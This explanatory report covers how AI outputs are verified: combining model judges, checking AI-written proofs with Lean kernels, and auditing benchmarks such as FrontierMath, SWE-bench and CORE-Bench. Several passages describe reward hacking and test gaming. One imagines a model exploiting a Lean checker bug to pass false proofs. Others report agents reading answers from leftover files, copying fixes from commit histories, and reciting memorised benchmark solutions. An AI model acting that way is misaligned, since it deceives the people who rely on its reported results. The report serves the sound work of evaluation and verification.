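|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 23.5 |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 19.7 |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 |
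| Perfect judge | 91.9% | 0 |

Averaging ten judges was worse than using no judges and taking the most common answer. Weaver, the researchers' own method, nearly closed the gap by combining up to 33 judges, giving more weight to the better ones and dropping the worst.

The gap is partly an artefact of multiple-choice questions, which made up three of the four benchmarks. A generator that guesses 100 times on a question with four options will almost certainly hit the right one, so getting at least one right answer doesn't always mean it could solve the problem. This is less of a problem on the mathematics benchmark, where the first answer was right 78.0% of the time, Weaver's choice 93.4% and a perfect judge's 98.6%.

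Weaver needs true labels for only about 1% of the questions, because it estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree. A simplified case shows how this can work without any true labels. Suppose half of all answers are good and judges A, B and C make independent errors. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Subtracting each pair's rate of disagreement from its rate of agreement gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these numbers is the product of the two judges' skills, where a judge with accuracy a has skill 2a − 1. A's skill squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its skill is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives an accuracy of 80% for B and 70% for C.

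The result holds only if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose A is still 90% accurate, but B and C are copies of the same judge, which is 80% accurate. They agree with each other every time and with A 74% of the time. The calculation would put B and C at 100% accuracy and A at 74%, so the method would trust the two copies of the worse judge over A. Real judges fall somewhere between independent and identical. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges helped less and less because the judges shared biases on hard questions.

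Weaver also did poorly on a set of olympiad problems for which few of the generator's answers were right. Right answers were similarly rare in the earlier example, so a judge that accepted few of the wrong answers still accepted ten of them for each right one. Generating more answers helped because it gave Weaver more right ones to choose from.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less compute to check answers. They suggest using Weaver's scores to train generators as well, but so far they have tested Weaver only on choosing among answers from generators that had never trained against it.

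## Machine-checked proofs of AI mathematics

A kernel, the small program that checks a formal proof, gives a generator much less to exploit than a trained judge does. In autumn 2026, mathematicians used kernels to check several AI proofs that nobody had fully read. The kernels seem to have worked well, but people disagreed about what some of the code had proved.

### How Lean checks a proof

All these proofs are in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 at Microsoft, where people used such tools to show that software had no bugs, as he told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

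Here is a definition that de Moura uses to introduce the language, followed by a small theorem:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem seven_is_odd : odd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

Under this definition, a number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. In the theorem, `odd 7` is the statement, and `⟨3, rfl⟩` is the *proof term*, which is the proof written as data. To prove that a suitable k exists, the term must include one and evidence that it works. Here k is 3, and `rfl` stands for the claim that both sides of 7 = 2 × 3 + 1 come to the same number. The kernel calculates both sides, finds them equal and accepts the proof. If k were 4 instead, the right side would come to 9, and the kernel would reject the proof.

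A proof about every number works the same way, except that the term is a function. The proof that the square of any odd number is odd is a function that takes an odd number n and the k for which n = 2k + 1, and returns 2k² + 2k, the corresponding k for n². For n = 5, k is 2 and the function returns 12, and 25 = 2 × 12 + 1. The kernel checks the algebra once, with n left as a symbol, so the result covers every odd n.

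People usually build long proof terms with *tactics*, commands that construct the term for them. A model can choose the tactics or write new ones. Any tactic may contain mistakes, but the finished term is a certificate in the sense of complexity theory. As de Moura explains, the kernel checks the term, so nobody has to trust whatever produced it.

Lean's kernel, like the verifier of a self-proving model, can hardly overstate a generator's ability, but it can understate that ability because a correct argument gets no credit until somebody has written it in Lean.

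Every proof also starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mathlib relies on three standard ones. *Propositional extensionality* treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. *Choice* lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection. *Quotient soundness* lets a proof group equivalent objects and treat them as equal. A Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem and shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

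### What people still have to trust

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a piece at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled version gave the whole string. The false proof evaluated the same expression both ways and concluded that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's theorem.

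The fault was outside the kernel. The proof used `native_decide`, a shortcut that adds an axiom and accepts the result of running compiled code in place of a proof. Anyone who listed the axioms would have seen a fourth beside the usual three. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem within about three hours and fixed the rest in five days.

Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts might find a similar bug, and might use it whenever a real proof was harder. Checks therefore need to become stricter as models improve, even when the checker is a fixed program.

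Lean source files are programs, so a malicious file could interfere with the computer that compiles it. One precaution is to check an exported copy of the proof, which contains only the proof data.

Another safeguard is to check a proof with several kernels. The reference kernel is in C++, and de Moura lists others, including nanoda, in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself. If their programmers worked separately, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake, and if two kernels disagree, at least one has a bug. This makes them a much better panel than nine model judges with similar training. But the kernels all apply the same logic, so a flaw in it would affect them all. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this. Each has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem unless something is wrong with set theory, on which most mathematicians already rely.

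Very large proofs can be hard for some kernels to process. The results in Lean FRO's *Checker "kiota"* come from a public test bench for kernels. They show that a new Rust kernel called kiota accepted all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes but apparently reached no verdict on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. (The Lean Focused Research Organisation, or Lean FRO, is the non-profit that develops Lean.)

Even with several kernels, people have to trust the hardware, the export and the standard axioms. They also have to be sure the theorem in the file is the one its author announced, and this caused far more trouble in the recent cases.

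### Navier–Stokes: one theorem, two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute offers $1 million for settling it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. The company released a 166-page written proof and a Lean version.

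According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it in another 17 hours, about a fifth of that time.

The official Navier-Stokes problem has four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D and does not intend to claim the prize. Both statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Many mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can break down without such a force, which OpenAI's theorem doesn't answer. A result can therefore match the official wording and still leave open the question that most interests experts.

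On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a simple example of how this can happen. The team gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. The model produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of translating the incorrect argument.

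In OpenAI's work they document two mismatches:

- **An estimate that needs an extra derivative.** One step solves an equation in which a function F is given. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The written proof breaks F into waves and adds up terms that shrink like the cube of the frequency, which is just fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink like the fourth power, and this costs one more derivative.
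- **A different bound on pressure.** Another step limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it comes from a substantially different argument.

The extra derivative seems harmless to the theorem. The functions are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order, and the weaker estimate was good enough for the rest of the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance about the intermediate steps of the written proof, so mathematicians should review that proof as they would any other paper. They do not claim that it is wrong.

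OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, as Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports, and said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

This probably happens because a model revises its Lean translation until the kernel accepts it, and no step compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument has a gap, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues add that translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't help, because somebody would still have to compare the two arguments.

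They also argue that no general method can resolve all the ambiguities in mathematical writing. They say this is, in a precise sense, harder than the halting problem: deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. But this result is about the worst case. No program can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof either, yet models regularly find proofs of particular statements. Faithful translation of particular papers may be just as achievable.

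The team noticed the problem after two weeks of detailed checking. Once they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the passage, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. The team had stated their suspicion in the prompts, so this doesn't show how well the model would search 166 pages unaided. But each report cited specific equations and lines of code, which the researchers could check without rereading everything else.

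Independent checkers have accepted the Lean code, de Moura told Superinteressante, but the written proof is taking longer to check. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he doubted that anyone had completely verified it "on the human side". IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which relays a Scientific American report, says experts said in October that the proof didn't seem to follow the approach of two Spanish mathematicians, which OpenAI had linked it to. If so, OpenAI's paper matched neither its description of the proof nor its code.

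### The 722 manuscripts and Yang–Mills

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the manuscripts, but not all, have Lean versions. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A month later, Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gave the number of manuscripts as 719, which suggests that OpenAI had withdrawn three.

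For a batch like this, it matters a great deal which results have formal proofs and whether the text matches them. Suppose a manuscript has a plus sign where it needs a minus, and the error breaks the argument. If the Lean proof had the same error, the kernel would reject it. But a model could correct the sign in the code and leave the text wrong, as happened with the cubic. Without a Lean version, the error remains until a reader finds it.

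OpenAI also published figures on how many problems the model attempted. These are essential for measuring its ability, because a list of verified successes shows what a model can do at least once but not how often it succeeds. For example, 300 solved problems would be a 75% success rate if the model had attempted 400, but less than 1% if it had attempted 40,000.

Yang–Mills theory underlies modern particle physics. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a *mass gap*, a minimum energy above that of empty space. On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists reviewed it. They said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports.

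The committee has since released the Lean code along with an assessment, but not the 1,147 pages. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argues that the code proves too little. He says it shows existence by *compactness*. Such an argument takes ever finer approximations to the theory and shows that some of them must approach a limit, without showing what the limit is like. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some number, but that number could be 0, 1 or anything in between.

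The official description of the problem excludes a proof by compactness unless further work establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. If Woit is right, the kernel accepted a valid proof of something that the description had already ruled out as a solution. His post is a polemic, and physicists may dispute his reading of the code. But he quotes the exclusion in full, so specialists can settle the question by comparing it with the statement of the Lean theorem, without reading the proof.

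### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge released only Lean code for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said a full written version would be unreadable and that he intends to write the argument up properly once he understands it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his warning that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", but he said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

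On November 21, the day after his announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean FRO endorsed their statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints it, and it sets out four checks:

1. *The statement is right.* The theorem is the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export file.
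3. *The code proves that statement.* The community wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checkers accepted the export, among them con-leche, con-ron and programs by outside contributors in other languages.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the code passed, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the versions for wider classes of functions that mathematicians also call by that name.

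The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the export. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had accepted the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the kernel's repeat check of the full export was still running on November 22. According to unwire.hk, the kernel had already replayed every module, so the unfinished run was probably a second pass over the complete file. The discrepancy matters little because other kernels had finished.

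By December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times. The rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The kernels checked the 17 million lines of Lean in a day, far faster than mathematicians could check a rival proof by hand. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote that proof, a 900-page draft, without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

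### The specification problem

Suppose someone mistypes the definition of odd at the start of this section as

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + 1
theorem eight_is_odd : odd 8 := ⟨7, rfl⟩
```

Every kernel will accept this theorem, and its proof uses no extra axioms. The word "odd" is only a label, and under this definition it applies to every number except zero. The specification problem is that a kernel can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what its author intended.

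Real mistakes are usually harder to see. In Lean, a function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero. A formula that is harmless on paper can therefore mean something unintended at a single point. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis excludes one such point, s = 1, where the zeta function has no true value and Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

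A theorem's conditions can also contradict each other. A theorem about every even number that is also odd is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such numbers. In a statement with twenty technical conditions, a reader could easily miss a conflict between two of them.

The most reliable way for auditors to catch these errors is to take the statement from someone who had no stake in the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis as part of a project for Mathlib before Alpöge announced his proof, so neither he nor Claude could have chosen a convenient version. In discussions, members of the Lean community recommend the same approach for other claims. Someone writes a challenge file that contains the statement and imports nothing outside Mathlib, and a tool called Comparator checks a submitted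 proof against that fixed statement.

Auditors can also test the definitions. With the faulty definition of odd, it takes one line to prove that 8 is odd, which exposes the mistake. A harder test for deeper definitions is whether known theorems follow from them. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions of the functions involved had been badly wrong.

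The audit only needs to cover the definitions in the final statement and the definitions those rely on, because only these affect what the theorem says. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need auditing, however strange they are, because the kernel checks that the conclusion follows. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was therefore as easy to audit when the proof had 17 million lines as it was after Alpöge's colleagues had cut the proof to about 76,000.

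Claude formally proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. The final theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, is simple enough that a schoolchild could check that it is stated correctly in Lean.

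Auditing work grows much faster when the statements are themselves the product. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. People consult a reference work for its individual definitions and theorems, so an auditor has to compare every one of them with the original, and the amount of auditing grows roughly in proportion to the number of pages.

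Checking that a written proof matches its code takes even more work, because it means comparing every step of the argument. This is why Hansen's team spent two weeks on a small part of OpenAI's paper.

Yang–Mills is difficult for a different reason. The disputed theorem may not be especially long, but only specialists can say what it would mean for the theory to exist. Famous old problems such as the Riemann hypothesis tend to have short statements that people have studied for decades. As models generate their own questions and definitions, fewer statements will have been studied for that long, and auditing them could take more expert time than any other part of the check.

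### A proof that nobody understands

Many mathematicians accept that these results are correct but are still dissatisfied. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states that a proof should give the highest degree of certainty and impart understanding, but a kernel can provide only the certainty.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting but said that as it stood it "doesn't teach us much". Both spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Claude's formalisation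 and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

Their complaint is partly about usefulness. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so proving it changed few minds. They hoped that a proof would require new methods they could apply elsewhere. A correct proof that nobody understands is still excellent evidence that a model can prove hard theorems. But understanding a proof also helps people find mistakes that the kernel can't detect. A reader who knew how the Navier–Stokes proof worked could have told OpenAI that its paper and its code made different arguments.

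Formalisation doesn't have to reduce understanding. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had doubts about one of his proofs and asked others to check it in Lean. Lean FRO (2026) describes how a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, even though they didn't fully understand it at the time. Scholze compared Lean to an assistant that guided people through a jungle. Much of the benefit came from people doing the work themselves, so it can be lost when a model does it in 11 days.

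Teams can also make a formal proof easier to follow with a *blueprint*, a map of its statements and how they depend on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how a blueprint for the prime number theorem let volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend work on one small goal at a time. The Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein published a draft explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof within two days. But if a model writes such an explanation, people have to check that it matches the code, which brings back the problem Hansen's team found.

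### From theorems to software

The same method can show that a program meets its specification. The specification is written as a statement about the program's behavior on every possible input, and the kernel checks a proof of that statement.

De Moura told Superinteressante that verifying a program used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. If models can write most of the proofs, that ratio should fall a lot. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours on Navier–Stokes, which gives some idea of how far it could fall, but programs, unlike mathematical proofs, usually don't come with an argument to formalise.

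Engineers have applied formal verification to real systems. Microsoft uses Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, a library in its products, according to a timeline published by the Lean FRO. Chip designers also use formal verification. Mehta mentions researchers in France who used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

The specification problem is usually worse for software than for mathematics. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a model could prove this in a line or two. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That rules out the empty-list program, but it doesn't limit how long a program may take or forbid it from leaking private data.

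Cryptographic algorithms suit the method well because their designers define exactly what they should compute. A benefits calculator is harder to verify because its specification is a law that somebody has to interpret. When a model translates an existing program into another language, as Claude did with Bun, the original can serve as the specification, and the proof has to show that both versions always behave the same way. The translation would then keep any bugs in the original. Nobody has a formal specification for a helpful summary or sound advice, so a kernel cannot check either one.

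## Audits of benchmarks and attempts to repeat AI research

A kernel can check a theorem, but most claims about AI systems rest on experiments. Researchers test such claims by repeating some part of the work, and the part they repeat determines which errors they can find.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 programming tasks. If it scores 77% in a rerun of the same tasks, the difference gives some idea of how much chance affects the score. Rescoring the original answers, perhaps by hand, may show that the first grader rejected good programs. But if 50 of the tasks have tests that don't match their descriptions, the model will probably fail them in every rerun, and rescoring with the same tests will reject its answers again. A replication with new tasks by different authors would probably give a higher score, and someone would then have to find out why.

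Auditors can also look for such faults directly, by reading the questions, the answer key and the records of what models did. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an AI agent must get a published paper's code running and answer questions about the results. (An agent is a model that can run programs and work through many steps on its own.) Language models searched the agents' logs for suspicious steps, and people checked every task that the models flagged or that an agent failed. The audit found 15 errors, such as wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some tasks, an agent could read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run.

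Reruns would not have exposed the shortcuts, because an agent that copies the right answer scores well every time. Many of the faults became visible only once agents were good at the tasks, since weaker agents hadn't got far enough to run into them. A benchmark that looked sound with last year's models may therefore need another audit with this year's.

Nadgir and colleagues ran each of five agents five more times and asked how confident it was after each attempt. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was only 32%, and it distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing. Evaluators therefore can't rely on an agent's stated confidence to decide which results need checking.

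### Errors in FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the 350 problems in FrontierMath, and a program scores each answer. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right but said people would review them before it published new scores.

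The corrected version came out on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of 350 (42%). The share was lower in May, but the review was still under way then, so the rise doesn't show how many errors the models missed. The published totals also don't show how many of the models' flags were false alarms.

An earlier warning came from a reader, who reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the first public example problem made no sense as stated. Its author confirmed that a formula was wrong. Apparently nobody had reported the mistake before, although anyone could read the problem. Most of the other problems are private, so outsiders could not check them for mistakes. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to some of them.

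Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. This fits the statistics of model judges, where an error that lowers every generator's score by about the same amount distorts the scores but preserves their order.

### Why wrong keys matter more near 100%

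If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%, and a system can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. These faulty keys account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves. A model that is right on half the questions scores 47.5%. Of the 52.5 points it loses, only 2.5, or about one in 20, are for right answers marked wrong. A model that is right on 99% of the questions loses 5.95 points, and 4.95 of those, or about five in six, are for right answers marked wrong.

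A score above the ceiling is a warning too. A model that scores 98% on this test must have matched some of the wrong answers in the answer key, and it may have seen them in training.

Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, 19 had to be corrected or removed. If each fault had caused the right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the corrected version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI normally bases its scores on the private problems. Tier 4 now has 41 of these, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and one remaining error could decide which of two leading models ranks first.

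### SWE-bench: tests that reject good programs

SWE-bench uses real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required the solution to be written in one way. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%,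 the tests covered features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose from those that models often failed. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. With this selection, the audit could find tests that reject good programs, but it would tend to miss tests that accept bad ones, because models pass those.

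With 82 problems out of reach, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it referred in its written reasoning to the software release that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required.

OpenAI used models to investigate whether other models had memorised the benchmark too. GPT-5 questioned three models from different developers about each problem for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much they revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three had seen at least some of the problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix. Readers can check the published examples without trusting either judge by comparing what a model recited with the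 original text.

### SWE-bench Pro and the tasks nobody reviewed

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside auditor who reviewed the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

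Models did much more of the work in OpenAI's audit this time. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before looking at the models' analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

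Both routes started from the filter's list, so people could clear tasks it had wrongly flagged but could not catch broken tasks it had missed. OpenAI reports no human review of the other 445 tasks. Checking a random sample of them would have helped estimate how many were broken. For example, if engineers had found faults in 6 of 60 sampled tasks, about 45 of the 445 would probably be broken.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores, while the other common faults mostly lower them. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so this model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and memorized solutions would explain others.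 The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

The evaluator should recalculate the 80.3% score using only the sound tasks. Adding back the broken tasks would not correct it, because some of them raised the score and others lowered it.

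### One model, two scores

Even with perfect questions and answer keys, a score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

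With the Standard harness, Astra could carry only the notes it wrote from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
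|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how these features affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

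ARC Prize uses the two scores to answer different questions. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. Both are legitimate, but an evaluator mustn't compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

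Giving every model the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 51% with a harness called CORE-Agent and 95% with OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anyone who tested both models only with CORE-Agent would badly underestimate GPT-5.4. A score should therefore be reported with its harness, settings and cost, and a replication should vary the harness.

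### Agents that reproduce published papers

Agents can now do some of the checking by repeating other people's experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent scored above 21% on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks in 2024, but one using a late-2025 model reached 78%, after which the maintainers called the benchmark solved. However, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench drew its papers from a site for code that already runs, which favours papers that are easy to reproduce.

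*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead used 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, chosen according to what their authors had released. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce, within a set tolerance, one result fixed in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The best success rate was 41% when the code, data and trained model had all been released, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code from the paper's description.

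Each agent tried each paper once, so the 41% figure (14 of 34 papers) has a standard error of about 8 points. None of the four agents used one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, which would probably do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

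These three situations can reveal different errors. Running the authors' code is close to a rerun and will repeat any bug in it. Writing new code is closer to a replication and could expose the bug, but every agent did worst at this. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have made a mistake or the paper's results may not be reproducible. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort in which people reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code.

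Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts. It treated each agent's report as a set of unverified claims, traced every number to the run that had produced it, and recalculated results from saved files when the records left doubt. An agent that copied a number from the paper got zero. Three people also graded the 396 attempts that got started, one person to each, without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts on which results the agents had reproduced matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82. (In PaperBench, another reproduction test, the judge reached 0.83 on individual criteria.)

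An F1 of 0.82 still leaves a lot of disagreement. The model confirmed 73 successes. If people had also confirmed 73, the two lists would have shared only about 60. That may be accurate enough to compare groups of papers, but not to announce that a particular paper has passed or failed.

For now, agents may be more useful as assistants. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproducing 20 papers took about half as long when they worked with an agent. The real time saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent ended unfinished at the three-hour limit.

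### Two unpublished questions

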